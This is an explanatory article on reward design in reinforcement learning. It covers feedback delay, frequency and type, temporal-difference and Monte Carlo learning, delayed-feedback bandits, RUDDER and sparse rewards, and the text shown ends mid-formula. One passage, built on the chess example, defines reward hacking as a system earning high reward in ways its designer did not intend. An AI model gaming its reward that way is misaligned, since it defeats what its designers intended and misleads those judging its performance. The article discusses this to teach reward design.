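# Reward design in reinforcement learning: the delay, frequency and type of feedback

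## What a reward signal is and what its designer chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and backgammon, control robots, choose which advertisement a website visitor sees, and train language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Designers specify what the system should achieve mainly through the reward. They choose which outcomes earn it, and also when, how often and in what form the system receives feedback. A reward can follow an action immediately or much later, and it can come after every action or only once in a thousand. Feedback can score what the system did or indicate what it should have done. The delay, frequency and type of feedback affect both what a system learns and how fast it learns.

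### The learning loop

Learning proceeds in steps. At each step the learner observes its situation (a "state", in the technical literature) and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and is in a new situation. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, number the steps from 0 and label the parts of step $t$ in this order:

$$S_t \;\rightarrow\; A_t \;\rightarrow\; R_{t+1},\ S_{t+1}$$

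Here $S$ stands for a situation, $A$ for an action and $R$ for a reward, so the reward $R_1$ follows the first action, $A_0$. The reward is always a single number, though it may be negative. Sutton and Barto count whatever computes the reward as part of the learner's surroundings, even if it sits inside the robot's own casing. The reward defines the task, so the learner must not be able to change it at will.

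An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. The policy is the rule the learner uses to pick its actions. It is usually probabilistic. The probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, and learning means changing these probabilities.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with less weight on the later ones:

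$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. In a task that never ends, discounting also keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

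The value function gives the return to expect from each situation if the learner keeps to its policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The learner has to estimate these values, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each visit to a situation. It can take a shortcut because $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The value of a situation follows from the next reward and the value of the next situation, so the learner can use its estimate for one situation to correct its estimate for the one before it.

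A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, illustrates these ideas. The learner starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Moving right out of cell 5 ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, and all other moves earn 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy of always moving right, cell 5 has a value of 1 because the next move earns the reward. Cell 4 is one move further away, so its value is 0.9. Cells 3, 2 and 1 have values of 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. A learner with these estimates can find its way out by moving towards the cell with the higher value. The values also depend on the policy. A learner that picks left or right with equal probability needs 30 moves on average to get out, and under that policy the value of cell 1 is only about 0.17.

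### Four ways to reward a walk down a corridor

Delay is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and a reward that the action helped to cause. Frequency is how often the learner receives informative feedback. The learner in the corridor receives a number at every step, but a zero that comes whichever way it moves doesn't show it which way to go. Type is whether the feedback is a score or an indication of the right action.

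The designer of the corridor could leave the reward at the exit or score every move, with +1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left. The designer could instead give these scores three moves late, or have a teacher name the correct move each time. Suppose the learner begins by moving right, left, right.

| Design | Feedback on right, left, right | Delay | Frequency | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
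| Reward at the exit only | 0, 0, 0 | four moves or more for the first move | once per episode | score |
| Score after every move | +1, −1, +1 | none | every move | score |
| Same scores, given late | nothing yet; +1, −1, +1 come with moves four to six | three moves | every move | score |
| Teacher names the move | "right", "right", "right" | none | every move | right action |

With late scores, the −1 for the step to the left arrives as the learner makes its fifth move. If that move is a step to the right, a learner that attributes each score to its latest action will lower its rating of a good move. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a reward. The exit reward also raises this problem, because the single 1 at the end follows every move of the episode, including any wasted steps to the left.

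The exit reward is both late and rare, so it is a poor way to judge the effect of either delay or frequency. If a learner does badly with the exit reward and well with a score after every move, the cause could be the delay, the shortage of feedback, or the designer's knowledge that the exit is on the right, which is built into the move scores. A fair test changes one thing at a time. The designer could test delay by giving the same scores either promptly or late. To test frequency, the designer could compare prompt scores for every move with prompt scores for one move in five, chosen at random.

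Many tasks naturally separate the delay of a reward from its rarity. If only one of a machine's thousand buttons gives a reward, and gives it immediately, the reward is rare but never late. This is spatial sparsity, where only a few of the possible actions or outcomes are rewarded. Temporal sparsity means that reward arrives only after long sequences of actions, often once per episode, as in the corridor with its exit reward. With either kind, a learner may "wander aimlessly for long periods of time", as Sutton and Barto put it. They credit Marvin Minsky with naming this the "plateau problem" in 1961.

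### Scores, instructions and the need to explore

Sutton and Barto distinguish the two types of feedback by whether they depend on the learner's action. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken. It indicates how good that action was, but not whether it was the best or worst possible. Purely instructive feedback indicates the correct action, whichever action the learner took. In the corridor, if the learner had gone left, its score would have changed from +1 to −1, but the teacher would still have named "right". Instructive feedback is the basis of supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples with the answers attached, such as images of letters labelled with the letters they show.

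A learner that receives only scores has to try different options. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare it to someone walking around with a mobile phone in an area of poor coverage. Each reading shows how good the signal is at the present spot, but not where it is better or which direction to walk. They trace the difficulty to logic. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory recognises the entry on seeing it and can stop, but nobody can tell which of two options is better without examining both.

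The corridor example understates this difficulty because it offers only two moves. A learner with the scale of scores built in could infer from a single −1 that the other move was right. Without the scale, it couldn't tell even from a +1 whether it had chosen the better move, since the other might earn +5. With a hundred possible moves, one bad score would still leave ninety-nine to choose from.

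Sutton and Barto measured what happens to a learner that does not explore enough. They generated 2,000 random problems, each resembling a slot machine with ten levers, each lever giving a noisy reward around its own fixed average. Each learner had 1,000 pulls per problem. One learner always pulled the lever with the best record so far. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per pull, when about 1.55 was possible, and it found the best lever in only around a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of the best lever had given poor rewards and it never went back. Another learner pulled a lever at random one time in ten. It usually found the best lever, but because it kept making random pulls, it never chose that lever more than 91 per cent of the time. A learner told the best lever at the start would not have needed to explore.

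A designer who gives scores often does so because nobody has the right answers. Barto and Dietterich mention master-level chess and the control of a national power grid, tasks that few people or none can do well but whose results people can judge. Anyone who has the right answers can turn them into scores by giving more reward for smaller errors, but in general there is no way to turn scores back into right answers. Barto and Dietterich see little reason to convert answers into scores, since this makes the problem harder.

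The type of feedback is independent of its delay. With the levers, feedback is an immediate score. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the general problem, which adds delayed reward because an action affects later situations and, through them, later rewards. Barto remarked in 1995 that matters would be simple if each trial consisted of one action and an evaluation of that action alone.

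### Comparisons and written criticism

People often give machines feedback that is neither a score nor an instruction, such as a preference comparison, in which a person looks at two attempts and picks the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a classification based on 141 papers, treats comparisons as evaluative but relative. That seems right. If one walk down the corridor took 7 moves and another took 15, a judge will prefer the walk of 7, but the learner can't tell from that preference that 5 would have been enough, or how much better 7 is than 15. Still, a comparison gives the learner a contrast that it would have to work out for itself from single scores. The judge can also compare single steps, longer stretches or whole episodes, so comparisons can be as frequent or as rare as any other feedback.

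Corrections are closer to instruction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats them as the relative version of demonstrations, just as comparisons are the relative version of ratings. But a correction is not purely instructive in Sutton and Barto's sense, because it also implies that the action was wrong, as *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) points out. If a teacher speaks up only after mistakes, the feedback depends on what the learner did, and the teacher's silence serves as a score.

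Written feedback can fall anywhere between the two types. "That was slow" is a score in words, and "go right" is an instruction. "The exit is on the right" is a description that doesn't evaluate any move, but it tells the agent which way to go from every cell. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proposes measuring this advantage with a quantity called the transfer eluder dimension. It depends on whether two guesses about the task can both fit all the feedback so far and still predict very different rewards for an untried action. When the feedback leaves little room for such disagreement, the dimension is small, a single comment reveals a lot about the reward, and learning from comments can be more efficient than learning from rewards.

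People who are free to give instructions may give other kinds of feedback instead. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports on 104 pairs of people who played ten games each, with one player teaching the other through written messages. Evaluative messages appeared in 63 per cent of the games, descriptive ones in 34 per cent, and direct commands in 6 per cent. Commands were rare partly because spelling out the best route was harder than describing what to look for.

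What a learner gets from a criticism also depends on how much of it the training method keeps. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) order current methods for language models by how much they compress the criticism. Some methods train on its full text. Others use it only to decide which attempts to keep as examples, or reduce it to a score for each step of the work. The methods that compress the most reduce a judgement between two answers to one number. According to *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), such numbers capture far less than the words did and are often impossible to interpret. They are practical, though, because, as Tayal and colleagues note, comparisons are easy to collect on a large scale, especially when another model does the judging.

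A single remark can yield both types of feedback. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a software assistant on what happens after each of its actions, including its users' replies. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", a second model extracts a score (+1, 0 or −1, by majority vote) and a short hint about what to change. "Thanks, looks good" yields only a score. Every turn the second model judges therefore gets a score, but only some get a hint. A designer who chooses a richer type of feedback may have to accept receiving it less often.

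### The reward and the intention behind it

Different reward designs can lead to different final behaviour, so the choice among them affects more than efficiency. Training increases the reward that the designer wrote down, and the designer's intention influences the learner only through the feedback.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto describes a robot in a maze that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. After a while, it shows no improvement. The reward doesn't favour speed, because walking straight to the exit and taking 500 moves both give a return of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, faster escapes have higher returns, with 0.656 for leaving in 5 moves and 0.047 for leaving in 30. A reward of −1 for every move also favours speed. In this task, the weight on delayed reward is therefore part of the goal.

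More frequent feedback carries a different risk. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns high reward in a way its designer did not intend. Sutton and Barto's rule is that the reward should convey what the designer wants, not how to get it. A score for every step to the right breaks this rule, and is harmless only because the designer is correct about where the exit is. If there were also a door on the left of cell 1, the scores would train the learner to walk away from it. A teacher who names each move would pass on the same mistake.

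Learning from instruction can limit a learner to its teacher's level, even when the teacher is good. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of human Go players, using nearly 30 million positions, and compared it with AlphaGo Zero, which used the same network design but learned by playing against itself. The network that imitated people played better at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better after a day of training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from scores instead of instructions, because AlphaGo Zero also searched through many possible continuations before each move, and its network trained on the results of that search as well as on wins and losses.

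According to Sutton and Barto, designers often find a reward by trial and error, adjusting it when the system learns something other than what they intended. The reward that works best may differ from the designer's goal, because a learner with little time or poor information about its surroundings sometimes gets closer to that goal by pursuing something else. Sutton and Barto give the example of animals, which cannot measure the nutritional value of most of what they eat and have evolved a liking for certain tastes instead. This liking serves them well until their surroundings change.

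## Theory of delayed rewards

In the corridor with the exit reward, the learner receives a single reward of 1 after at least five moves and has to use it to improve its estimates for cells it left earlier. How much this delay slows learning depends on the algorithm. Theorists have proved many results about the common algorithms, and each result holds for every task that meets its assumptions. However, many of the proofs assume that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each situation, and a game like chess has far too many situations for that.

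### Carrying a reward back

Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every cell and walks straight to the exit in each episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Each update moves an estimate towards a target by a fraction of the distance between them. This fraction is the step size $\alpha$, here 0.5.

One-step temporal-difference learning builds its target from the next reward and the current estimate for the next situation:

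$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

In the first episode, each of the first four moves earns 0 and leads to a cell whose estimate is 0, so the error $\delta_t$ is 0 and no estimate changes. The move out of cell 5 produces an error of 1, which raises the estimate for cell 5 to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from cell 4 leads to cell 5, so the estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Value moves back one cell per episode and reaches cell 1 in the fifth, when the estimate for cell 1 rises to about 0.02.

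Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode and uses the return that actually followed:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,]$$

The return from cell 1 is $0.9^4$, or 0.656, so the cell's estimated value rises to 0.33 after one episode. One-step learning takes nine episodes to reach that value.

Eligibility traces give results between these two. Each situation has a trace $z(s)$, which goes up by 1 when the learner visits it and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every later step. The designer sets $\lambda$, the trace-decay parameter, between 0 and 1. Each error then changes every estimate in proportion to its trace:

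$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,z(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.8, each move multiplies a trace by 0.72. When the learner leaves the corridor, the trace of cell 1 is $0.72^4$, or 0.27, and the cell's estimate rises to 0.13. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives one-step learning, and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the Monte Carlo result in this episode.

| Cell | One-step learning | Traces, $\lambda = 0.8$ | Monte Carlo | True value |
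|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The table gives the estimates after one episode. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proved that the first update to reach an early situation shrinks exponentially with its distance from the reward, and that traces also fade exponentially. They conclude that temporal-difference learning needs exponentially many updates as the delay grows. This overestimates the number needed in the corridor, where later updates quickly add to the tiny first one. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for a cell $n$ moves from the exit reaches half its true value after $2n-1$ straight walks, or 99 walks for a cell 50 moves away. They have in mind tasks where chance or exploration changes the route between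 episodes, so the learner seldom retraces the path along which value has begun to spread.

### Bias and variance

Monte Carlo learning looks better in this example because a straight walk down a corridor involves no randomness. In most tasks, each method has a drawback.

One-step learning relies on estimates that are themselves unfinished, and this makes its targets biased. Sutton and Barto give a limit on the bias for targets that use $n$ actual rewards before falling back on an estimate. On average, such a target is wrong by at most $\gamma^n$ times the worst error among the current estimates. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is 90 per cent of the worst error for one step and 35 per cent for ten. If the learner has a separate estimate for each situation and keeps to one policy, the bias disappears with enough experience. It can persist when many situations share the same adjustable numbers,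 as they do in a neural network. For the simplest case, a weighted sum of features in a task that never ends, the final squared error of learning with traces is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}$$

times the smallest error possible. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the factor is 10 for one-step learning, 2.8 for $\lambda = 0.8$ and 1 for $\lambda = 1$.

Monte Carlo learning avoids this bias, but its targets vary more because a return includes the effects of everything that happened before the reward arrived. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write the variance of the return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

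$$V^\pi(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[r] + \gamma^2\big(\mathrm{Var}[q^\pi(s',a')] + \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s',a')]\big)$$

where $q^\pi$ is the expected return from a situation and an action, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next ones. The terms stand for luck in the next reward, luck in what comes next, and all the luck after that. One-step learning drops the last term, because it uses a stored estimate in place of the rest of the episode.

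In a simple example, a learner chooses between an action worth 10 and one worth 11. Twenty-five coin tosses then each add or subtract 1, and the learner sees only the total. The tosses give the total a standard deviation of 5, so the learner would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference of 1 equalled two standard errors. With 100 tosses, it would need about 800 tries of each.

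Delaying rewards can also make an action's return depend on luck from before the action. In a game that awards points after every move, the return from move 20 counts only the points from then on. If the game gives only the final total, the return from move 20 also reflects luck in the first 19 moves, unless the learner's state description includes the score so far. For the first move, the undiscounted return is the same either way.

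Sutton and Barto illustrate the advantage of relying on estimates with eight short episodes. One goes from situation A to situation B and earns nothing. The other seven start in B, and six of them earn 1. Since six of the eight episodes that visit B earn 1, B's estimated value is 0.75. Monte Carlo learning estimates A's value as 0, since the only episode through A earned nothing. One-step learning, run repeatedly over the same data, estimates it as 0.75 because A led to B. The Monte Carlo estimate for A fits the data perfectly, but 0.75 is the better prediction if what happens next depends only on the present situation.

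In Sutton and Barto's simulations of a random walk over five cells, one-step learning gave more accurate estimates than Monte Carlo learning, averaged over 100 runs. In a walk over 19 cells, methods between these two extremes did best, both those using several actual rewards and those using eligibility traces. Sutton and Barto knew of no proof that either one-step or Monte Carlo learning is faster in general.

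### Where the variance enters a policy gradient

Some algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. The basic one is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in the late 1980s. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that set the policy's probabilities, then after each episode REINFORCE makes this update for every action taken:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,G_t\,\nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

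The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and the return $G_t$ sets the size of the change. Chance events throughout the episode affect the return and therefore the update. In the corridor, every episode that reaches the exit has positive returns, so even a wasted step to the left has an update that, taken alone, makes that step more likely. The policy improves only because steps to the right tend to have higher returns and so get larger increases.

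A baseline $b(S_t)$, often an estimate of the situation's value, makes the updates less erratic. The algorithm subtracts it from the return:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,[\,G_t - b(S_t)\,]\,\nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

Take the choice between 10 and 11 again, without the coin tosses. Suppose that the policy picks each action half the time and that $\theta$ is a single number that favours the better action as it rises. The last factor is then +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the other. Without a baseline, and leaving out the step size, the updates are +5.5 and −5. They average +0.25, but each one is about twenty times as large as the average. With a baseline of 10.5, both updates are +0.25. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the baseline's contributions cancel:

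$$\sum_a b(s)\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

A baseline that depends only on the situation cannot remove luck that comes after the action. With the 25 tosses restored, the baseline reduces the standard deviation of the updates from 5.8 to 2.5, which is still ten times the average update. Replacing the rest of the return with a stored estimate would also remove the noise from the tosses, but would introduce the bias of one-step learning. Algorithms that do this are called actor–critic methods.

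Even so, baselines can help a great deal. When Sutton and Barto tested REINFORCE on a short corridor, averaging over 100 runs, it learned much faster with a baseline than without one. The version with a baseline used a step size 16 times as large as the one that worked best without it.

### Late rewards with and without labels

These difficulties come largely from not knowing which action to credit. Researchers can study delay without this uncertainty in bandit problems, where a learner makes a series of choices with no lasting consequences, such as pulls on a ten-lever slot machine. If each late reward is labeled with the pull that earned it, the learner has to wait but never has to guess which pull to credit. For example, a website may show an advertisement and learn hours later whether that visitor clicked.

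Theorists measure a learner's performance by regret, the total reward from always pulling the best single lever minus the learner's total. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that the effect of delay on regret depends on whether the levers' average rewards stay fixed.

When they do, delay adds a limited amount to the regret. Joulani and colleagues run an ordinary bandit algorithm inside a program that stores incoming rewards in a separate queue for each lever. When the inner algorithm selects a lever, it receives the next reward from that lever's queue. If the queue is empty, the outer program keeps pulling the lever until a reward arrives. The order of independent draws from a fixed distribution doesn't matter, so the inner algorithm works as if there were no delay. The cost is some surplus pulls:

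$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G^*_{i,n}]$$

Here $R_n$ is the regret after $n$ pulls and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average reward of lever $i$ and that of the best lever. $G^*_{i,n}$ is the largest number of rewards from lever $i$ outstanding at any one time. It can't exceed the longest delay.

Delay often adds little regret. Joulani and colleagues prove a similar bound for UCB1, a standard algorithm that pulls the lever with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. For two levers with a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 pulls, the upper bound on regret is 737 without delay and 747 with a delay of 99 pulls. After a million pulls, the delay would still add only about 10 to the bound. The proof assumes that a reward's delay is unrelated to its size. That assumption would fail if sales took days to report and refusals arrived at once, and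 the learner's early record would then make every advertisement look worse than it was.

Rewards may also change over time in any way at all, as if an opponent had written them down in advance. Theorists call this the adversarial case. Reordering rewards is no longer safe, so Joulani and colleagues use several copies of an algorithm, each of which waits for its own reward before choosing again. A constant delay of $\tau$ pulls requires $\tau+1$ copies, and each makes only $n/(\tau+1)$ choices. If regret normally grows with $\sqrt{n}$, the total grows with

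$$(\tau+1)\sqrt{n/(\tau+1)} = \sqrt{\tau+1}\,\sqrt{n}$$

A delay of 99 pulls multiplies the upper bound on regret by 10. Joulani and colleagues did not rule out a better bandit algorithm.

Later work found better methods. For adversarial problems with $K$ levers and $T$ pulls, they achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all delays. With 10 levers, 10,000 pulls and each reward delayed by 99 pulls, this is about 1,300, against about 3,200 for the copying method, ignoring constants and logarithms. The delay no longer multiplies the regret due to the number of levers, but the regret it adds still grows with the length of the run.

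The sum of delays, $D$, can overstate how much the delays hurt learning. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes a run in which only the first reward is late, arriving at the very end. $D$ then equals $T$, although the learner has missed only one reward out of thousands. The algorithm in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019) can skip such rewards, each of which then adds about 1 to the regret bound. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) proves that no algorithm can improve on the resulting guarantee without further assumptions.

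A designer may not know whether rewards will be stable. The algorithm in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) first assumes they are, then switches to an adversarial method if the data contradict this. Its regret matches the known lower limits in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. For stable rewards, its delay penalty is also smaller than that of Joulani and colleagues by a factor of about $K$, the number of levers, because the penalty depends on the average gap between the levers and the best one instead of the sum of the gaps.

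When delayed rewards aren't labeled with the actions that earned them, a learner can credit them to the wrong actions. Suppose lever A gives an average reward of 0.6 and lever B gives 0.4, every reward arrives three pulls late, and the learner alternates between the levers. Each reward from A then arrives just after a pull of B, and vice versa. A learner that credits each reward to the latest pull will estimate B's average reward at 0.6 and A's at 0.4, and it will become more confident in these wrong estimates as it keeps alternating.

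In one version of this problem, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. Schlisselberg and colleagues trace this version to 2018 work by Pike-Burke and others. One remedy is to pull the same lever many times in a row. If rewards are delayed by three pulls and the learner pulls one lever 30 times, all but the first three rewards to arrive in that time must come from that lever. This lets the learner attribute each reward to a lever, but prevents it from switching levers quickly.

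This remedy works only if actions have no lasting consequences. A learner in the corridor can't repeat a move under the same conditions, because the move takes it to another cell. A label wouldn't solve the problem either, because the reward on the shortest route depends on all five moves.

### The discount factor is part of the goal

The discount factor $\gamma$ and the trace-decay parameter $\lambda$ both reduce the influence of late rewards. Changing $\gamma$ changes the true values being estimated. When each state has its own estimate, changing $\lambda$ instead affects how quickly and how noisily the estimates approach those values.

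Whether a learner should take a reward of 1 now or wait seven steps for a reward of 2 depends on its discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth $2 \times 0.9^7$, or 0.96, so the best policy is to take the 1. At 0.95, it is worth 1.40, so the best policy is to wait. The best choice switches at about 0.906. More training won't make a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 wait, because taking the 1 is the correct solution to the problem its designer set.

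A designer might lower the discount factor to speed up learning. This reduces the noise from distant events, because the variance formula contains $\gamma^2$, but it can also change which behaviour is best. Sutton and Barto note that discounting can represent a chance that the episode ends at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that chance is 10 per cent, so the learner has a 48 per cent chance of still being in the episode to collect a reward after seven steps. If the task carries no such risk, the learner will give too little weight to delayed rewards.

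Delaying all rewards equally doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If two rewards both came ten steps later, each would be multiplied by $\gamma^{10}$ and their ranking would stay the same. Delay changes the goal when it is longer for some outcomes than for others, as in a task where good work is rewarded later than careless work.

### Moving the reward to the step that caused it

Instead of carrying a late reward back through many updates, an algorithm can rewrite the record of an episode so that each step receives its share at once. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this reward redistribution, and RUDDER is their algorithm for it. A neural network with a memory for sequences studies completed episodes and learns to predict the final return from what has happened so far. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. With perfect predictions, the average new reward for a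 step is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}] = q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

where $q^\pi$ refers to the original task. In a task that ends in success (1) or failure (0), this is the change in the probability of success. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.5 after the first action, 0.8 after the second and 0.6 after the third, and the attempt then succeeds. The new rewards are 0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, with a final correction of +0.4. They add up to 1, the same as the original reward. After a failure, the correction would be −0.6 and the total would be 0.

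The best policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor, because every episode keeps its original total reward. This requires a discount factor of 1, since otherwise a reward moved to an earlier step would be worth more. With perfect predictions, no step has any delayed reward left to estimate, so the learner only needs to average the immediate reward for each action.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a watch repairer who must decide whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The profit depends partly on later delivery costs, and many of these, such as those from bad-weather delays, are unrelated to the brand. A Monte Carlo learner has to average them out over many sales. A network that recognises the signs of bad weather can attribute those costs to the weather, which makes the estimate of the brand's profit less noisy.

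Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with other methods on three small artificial tasks. In one, an agent could run away from a bomb at once or first try to defuse it. Trying to defuse it gave a higher reward on average, but only at the end, and every step towards the bomb brought a small penalty. RUDDER learned faster at every delay tested in all three tasks, and its advantage grew with the delay, apparently exponentially. The researchers designed the tasks to expose the weaknesses of the other methods, so the comparison favoured RUDDER.

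The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, sped up learning in 32 games and slowed it in 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. The clearest gains came in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the network moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that training the network takes extra time, that very long sequences cause problems, and that wrong predictions can create misleading rewards. The network also needs episodes with different outcomes to learn what separates them.

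Several later methods simplify the prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward for each step by minimizing the squared error between the sum of the rewards and the episode's return. Another spreads the return evenly over all the steps. This can help because an action that occurs mostly in good episodes gets a higher average reward than one that occurs mostly in bad episodes. A third fits the return using random selections of steps, which takes less computation but is somewhat less accurate.

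Other researchers try to identify more directly what caused the outcome. Selvakumar (2026) explains in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* that hindsight credit assignment starts from an observed outcome and estimates which action was responsible, while counterfactual methods use a learned model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Selvakumar's own method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the situation the learner's actions control, and credits only the decisions that changed those parts. On a watch-repair task where one decision determined the return 50 steps later, it took an average of 1,532 episodes over 20 runs to make the right decision about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The task suits the method because the learner sees the whole situation as a short list of numbers. For a language model working through a long series of software commands,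 Selvakumar found the test impractical and instead used a simple rule that gives extra credit to commands that change something.

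## Theory of infrequent rewards

Every method for carrying a reward back to earlier steps requires the learner to receive a reward first. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the learner receives a reward of 1 at the end only if all 20 are correct. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences, so a learner that chooses at random earns the reward about once in a million episodes.

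### Before the first reward

Until the first success, every return is 0. If the learner's estimates also start at 0, one-step learning has no errors to correct, and eligibility traces only spread an error of 0 over more situations. REINFORCE multiplies each update by 0. RUDDER's network is trained only on failures, so it correctly predicts a return of 0 after every step, which leaves no reward to redistribute.

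A learner that never repeats a sequence needs fewer episodes, about 524,000 on average. If every sequence is equally likely to be correct, no algorithm can improve on this average, because each failure rules out only one sequence.

The difficulty here comes more from the reward being all or nothing than from its delay. If the reward were instead the number of correct choices, still given only at the end, the learner could find the correct sequence after 21 episodes by trying any sequence, then changing one choice at a time and checking whether the total rose or fell.

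Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran into this barrier with a small language model. They gave it a list of connections describing a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. Only a correct path earned a reward. They trained the model with a standard algorithm and with three methods meant for hard tasks. The first improves credit assignment by running many continuations from each intermediate step, the second adds rewards for steps that make success more likely, and the third encourages varied answers. The model's success rate stayed at zero with all four. On a smaller network of three branches with three nodes each, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 per cent, it learned the task with all four.

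The rewards for intermediate steps failed because they also depended on successes. The two methods that used them scored each step by how often continuations from it succeeded, so when none did, every step got the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh then computed the scores with stronger helper models that solved the hard task 65 or 85 per cent of the time. At least half of the scores were now informative, but the trained model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too unlike the model in training.

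Adding easier examples did work, but the choice of examples mattered. When half of the training problems had five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard task with the standard algorithm. When the easier problems had two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When they had five very short branches, it learned to look the answer up directly. Neither habit helped on the large network. The experiment covers one model and one kind of puzzle, but the reason the standard algorithm stalled applies generally, since its updates are proportional to differences in reward.

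### Separating the two kinds of sparsity

The 20-choice task combines temporal sparsity (the reward comes only at the end) with spatial sparsity (almost no sequence earns it). Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, built a mathematical model in which they could vary the two independently. An agent pursues a target that may be moving. At the start of an episode it observes some information about the target, such as its velocity. It then makes $M$ moves in a space of $D$ dimensions and receives the return

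$$G = g\,\big(\tfrac{\kappa}{2\pi}\big)^{D/2}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\|x_T-f\|^2\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\Delta t\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\|u_t\|^2$$

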